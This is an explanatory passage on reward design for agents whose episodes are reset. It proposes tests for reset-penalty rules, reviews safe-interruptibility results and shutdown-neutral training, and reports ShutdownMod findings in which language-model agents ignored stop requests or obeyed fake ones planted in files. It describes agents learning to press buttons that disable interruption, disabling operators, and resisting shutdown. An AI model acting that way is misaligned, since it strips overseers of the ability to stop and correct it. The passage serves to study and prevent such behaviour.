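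The easiest test needs no new training. It uses the step-by-step log of a finished run to recalculate the score with the episode boundaries moved and the actual resets left where they happened. A rule passes if no policy's score changes by more than a rounding error. The sum per episode fails, because cutting each of Stay's episodes after the fifth step lowers its average from 13 points to 6.5 although the robot did nothing differently. A discounted sum that restarts at each boundary also fails. The ledger score passes because it charges for resets, not boundaries. This test checks only the formula, so a rule can pass even if its charge is wrong.

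A script can test the charge by making some progress and then returning to the starting state, once by undoing its work and once by resetting. The undiscounted ledger total over each loop must be zero or less. For the shelving robot, putting away five items and resetting gives 5 − 5 = 0. A program can also search the logs for two moments with the same state and add up the ledger between them, which may reveal loops that nobody thought of. The recorded state has to include completed work. Otherwise, a delivery robot that returned to its depot after twenty deliveries would seem to be back in its starting state.

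Metoyer's experiments suggest a test of what agents learn. A designer can train agents with and without an extra action that triggers a reset, using the same random seeds. The action should carry no penalty beyond what the scoring rule deducts. The rule passes if task success with the action stays within a margin, fixed beforehand, of task success without it. Training reward can't replace task success as the measure, because Metoyer's agents collected nearly all the available intrinsic reward while most runs failed the task.

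An agent may fail because resetting yields too much reward, or because random exploration triggers resets so often that the agent never gets far. A control run in which the program resets the environment at random, equally often, helps distinguish these causes. If success also falls in the control run, frequent resets alone could explain the failure.

The remaining test compares reward per attempt started with reward per attempt finished. Suppose 80 of 100 attempts finish early in training and score 0.5 on average, while later only 50 finish but score 0.7. If unfinished attempts earn nothing, reward per attempt started has fallen from 0.40 to 0.35. A run passes if both measures rise, and fails if reward per attempt finished rises while reward per attempt started falls, as in this example.

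These statistics help to catch problems during a run:

| Statistic to plot | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Resets per 1,000 steps, by cause | Agent-caused resets rise but task success does not |
| Value handed back, as a share of reward | The share approaches 100%, as under Harvest |
| Reward per attempt started and per attempt finished | The gap widens |
| Task success, separate from shaping and step grades | It falls while training reward rises |
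| Steps and segments per attempt | They grow without better results |
| Share of groups whose scores differ | It approaches zero |
| Share of human stop requests that the agent obeys | It falls |

### Wrong prices and noisy scores

For the shelving robot, a rough estimate of the charge is enough. If the designer charges 3 points per reset instead of 5, never resetting scores 36, Stay scores 30 and Harvest scores 22, so the order is still right. Stay scores higher than Harvest as long as the charge is above the break-even value of 2.

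Too large a penalty can also deter useful resets. Suppose the robot is jammed with ten steps left. A reset takes one step, after which it could earn 12 points in the remaining nine. With a penalty of 5, resetting gains 7 points, but with a penalty of 20 it loses 8, so the robot does better by staying jammed. The best penalty also varies between settings. Hisaki and Ono report that an earlier algorithm, ATRPO, used a fixed penalty of 100 in its simulated robot tasks, ten times the value that worked best in their own tests on Ant. The difficulty of choosing a penalty is one reason to limit the frequency of resets instead.

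Scoring across resets also makes learning noisier. Over 33 steps, Stay produces three episode scores but only one fixed-budget score. With GRPO, attempts that began in the same state may also be in different states after their first reset, and their scores then differ partly for that reason.

A trainer can keep the shorter samples by scoring each episode separately and charging for time. If ρ is the current estimate of ledger points per step, and there are no other reset costs, then

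episode score = reward − value handed back − ρ × steps

Hisaki and Ono's algorithm similarly learns from each reward minus the average reward, ρ. If the robot currently follows Stay, ρ is 24/33 ≈ 0.73. An episode of Stay then scores 13 − 5 − 8 = 0, and one of Harvest scores 5 − 5 − 2.2 = −2.2. An extra step of shelving adds 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 to the score, so training also favours longer episodes, which is right in this example. But if the estimate of ρ is too low, the agent will prolong episodes that it should end.

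### Charging for resets can discourage agents from being stopped

The most serious objection to penalizing resets is that the agent may learn to prevent people from resetting or stopping it. This incentive exists even without a penalty. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, points out that a shutdown that scores zero is like any other early ending, so an agent may gain by avoiding it or by seeking it.

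In one of these environments, the agent may be interrupted in a cell on its way to a goal, and a button on a longer route disables the interruption. *Parenting* (2019) uses a version in which the agent has a 50 per cent chance of freezing there for the rest of the episode. An agent rewarded for speed learns to press the button.

Suppose the direct route scores 40 if the agent gets through and 0 if it freezes, with equal probability, and the route past the button always scores 36. The direct route averages 20, so pressing the button is already the better choice. Subtracting 5 points for each interruption lowers the direct route's average to 17.5, which makes pressing the button even more attractive.

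The agent does not need to understand what the button does. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) explains that an agent may lock a door or disable the human operator while exploring, and discover only that its trials then last longer and earn more reward.

An obvious response is to charge only for resets that the agent causes. This removes the extra penalty for human interventions, but it has three weaknesses:

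- The agent still loses the reward it would have earned if nobody had stopped it.
- The agent can provoke a free reset, for example by making a mess that a technician has to tidy up.
- The trainer has to decide who caused each reset, and the cause may be unclear if a person stops a robot that was about to fall.

Orseau and Armstrong warn in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that dropping interrupted attempts from the data is also likely to bias learning. The earlier result about unfinished responses suggests one way this could happen. If only uninterrupted attempts count, an agent benefits when people interrupt its bad ones.

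A more even-handed approach is to compensate the agent for whatever a human intervention changes. If v is the agent's estimate of future reward, the adjustment for a reset that a person orders is

adjustment = v(state before) − v(state after)

The adjustment credits the agent when a reset takes away a nearly finished job and deducts the same amount when a reset hands back easy work, so the agent gains nothing by provoking a technician into a reset. It replaces the usual deduction for value handed back. The clock should also pause while a person is in control, or the lost steps will still count against the agent.

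Orseau and Armstrong trace the idea of compensatory rewards to an earlier paper by Armstrong. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so trips outside average only 0.5. The robot learns to stay inside, although the designer considers the outside work more important. If a compensatory reward gave the robot credit for the trips that people cut short, going outside would again be worth 1.

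If errors in the value estimates make the compensation too large, the agent gains from being stopped, and if they make it too small, the agent gains from avoiding being stopped. Full compensation also gives the robot no reason to avoid calling out the technician unnecessarily, so a designer cannot use the same penalty both to discourage unnecessary call-outs and to leave the agent indifferent to them.

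### Algorithms that ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong change the learning algorithm instead of the reward. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as part of the environment. When a person presses the interrupt button, the agent switches to a different policy, such as one that stops all movement. Learning is safely interruptible if the agent's own policy still approaches the one that would be best if it were never interrupted again.

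Whether this holds depends on the learning target. Let q(s, a) be the estimated value of taking action a in state s. Q-learning uses

r + γ · (highest q(s′, a) over all actions a)

while Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses

r + γq(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that actually follows. An interruption can change a′ but not the highest available value, so it affects Sarsa's estimates and not those of Q-learning.

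A two-state example with γ = 0.5 shows the consequence. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 on every step without interruption, for a discounted total of 1.8, or it can earn 1 and move to the second state. There it earns 1 again unless an interruption forces it to take an action worth nothing. Moving to the second state is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if interruptions succeed at least half the time. An agent that includes interruptions in its estimates therefore avoids the second state.

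Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in a finite environment where every state can be reached from every other. They also made Sarsa safely interruptible by drawing the next action in its update, a′, from the agent's own policy instead of using the action imposed on the agent. Both results require some interruptions to fail at first so that the agent can still explore, but the probability that an interruption takes effect can rise gradually towards 1.

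Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to any change between the action an agent chooses and the one it carries out. Methods that simply search for the policy with the most reward, such as evolution strategies, have an incentive to avoid such changes, but Q-learning does not. The repaired form of Sarsa also ignores the changes, even though it learns about the policy it is currently following. This disproves an earlier hypothesis that only algorithms able to learn from another policy's actions would ignore them.

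An algorithm that ignores interruptions by ignoring every difference between chosen and actual actions will not learn to avoid some kinds of damage. For example, a robot that damages its own motors can no longer carry out some actions, and the same mathematics covers this case.

These guarantees do not extend to most training of language models. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly could easily be made safe, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, as not safely interruptible without modification. The guarantees also cover only imposed actions, whereas a reset moves the agent to a new state. Q-learning would attribute that jump to the agent's last action unless the trainer left the jump out of the update. In the grid experiments by Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, leaving it out kept the best policy the same.

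### Making agents neutral about episode length

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried to remove the preference for longer episodes altogether. Their agents collect coins in small grids and can press a button that delays shutdown. Each agent plays a series of episodes in the same grid without remembering its earlier choices. The reward for a coin of value c is

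reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c / m

where i is the number of the episode, k is the number of possible episode lengths, and a is how often the agent has already chosen its current length. The divisor m is the most it could have collected in an episode of that length, and λ is 0.9.

Suppose the agent can choose between two lengths and chose the longer one in the first episode. In the second episode, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, while choosing the shorter one multiplies it by about 1.05. Since the agent cannot remember what it chose, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

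In unseen grids, agents trained this way scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with a related algorithm on a measure of neutrality, where 1 means an even split between two lengths. They also collected a share of the coins available at their chosen length that was 11 and 18 per cent higher than ordinary agents' share. A summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports tests in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model.

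Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that longer episodes are often worth having. If a short episode offers a coin worth 2 and a long one offers a coin worth 4, a neutral agent averages 3, while one that always chooses the long episode gets 4. If the long episode's coin is worth 100, the averages are 51 and 100. The usefulness measure leaves out this loss because it compares each agent only with the best result for the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

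A fixed budget of steps avoids part of this conflict, since the agent cannot earn more by extending its total time. It does not help if the agent can change the budget, or if part of the budget is used up when a human stops the agent.

### Testing how an agent responds to a stop request

The formal guarantees do not cover language models, so a designer who penalizes these models for time or resets should add an interruption test to the other four tests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable method, in which researchers insert a request to stop into the record of a partly completed task and observe what the agent does next. The agent can check a digital signature to confirm whether the request is genuine.

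In 63,000 trials with seven models, agents failed to comply with 0.8 per cent of requests on one programming benchmark, 3.6 per cent on a benchmark of terminal tasks, and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with developers. In those sessions, about three fifths of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine.

Researchers disagree about how far this reflects a wish to avoid shutdown. Thorstad reviews an earlier experiment in which three leading models often kept working on maths problems after a warning that they would be shut down. In follow-up work, clearer instructions about how to shut down eliminated the resistance in the three models tested. This suggests that the models in the earlier experiment were confused about their instructions, but confusion explains less well why the agents that checked a signature then carried on.

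Messages about remaining steps should look different from orders to stop. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, agents failed to comply most often with stop requests that mentioned a nearly exhausted token budget. The rate was 20.6 per cent on the programming benchmark and 31.1 per cent on the terminal tasks, compared with 0.9 and 3.1 per cent for requests from a human overseer. Some agents treated the budget message as a reason to hurry. Kimi K3, for example, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Training with a visible budget could strengthen this habit, although nobody appears to have tested that.

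An agent can also stop too readily. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32. Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none, but it also ignored many genuine requests. The interruption test therefore needs to measure how often the agent obeys genuine requests and how often it obeys fake ones, both before and after training with the new scoring rule. The rule passes if, after training, the agent obeys genuine requests at least as often as before and fake ones no more often.
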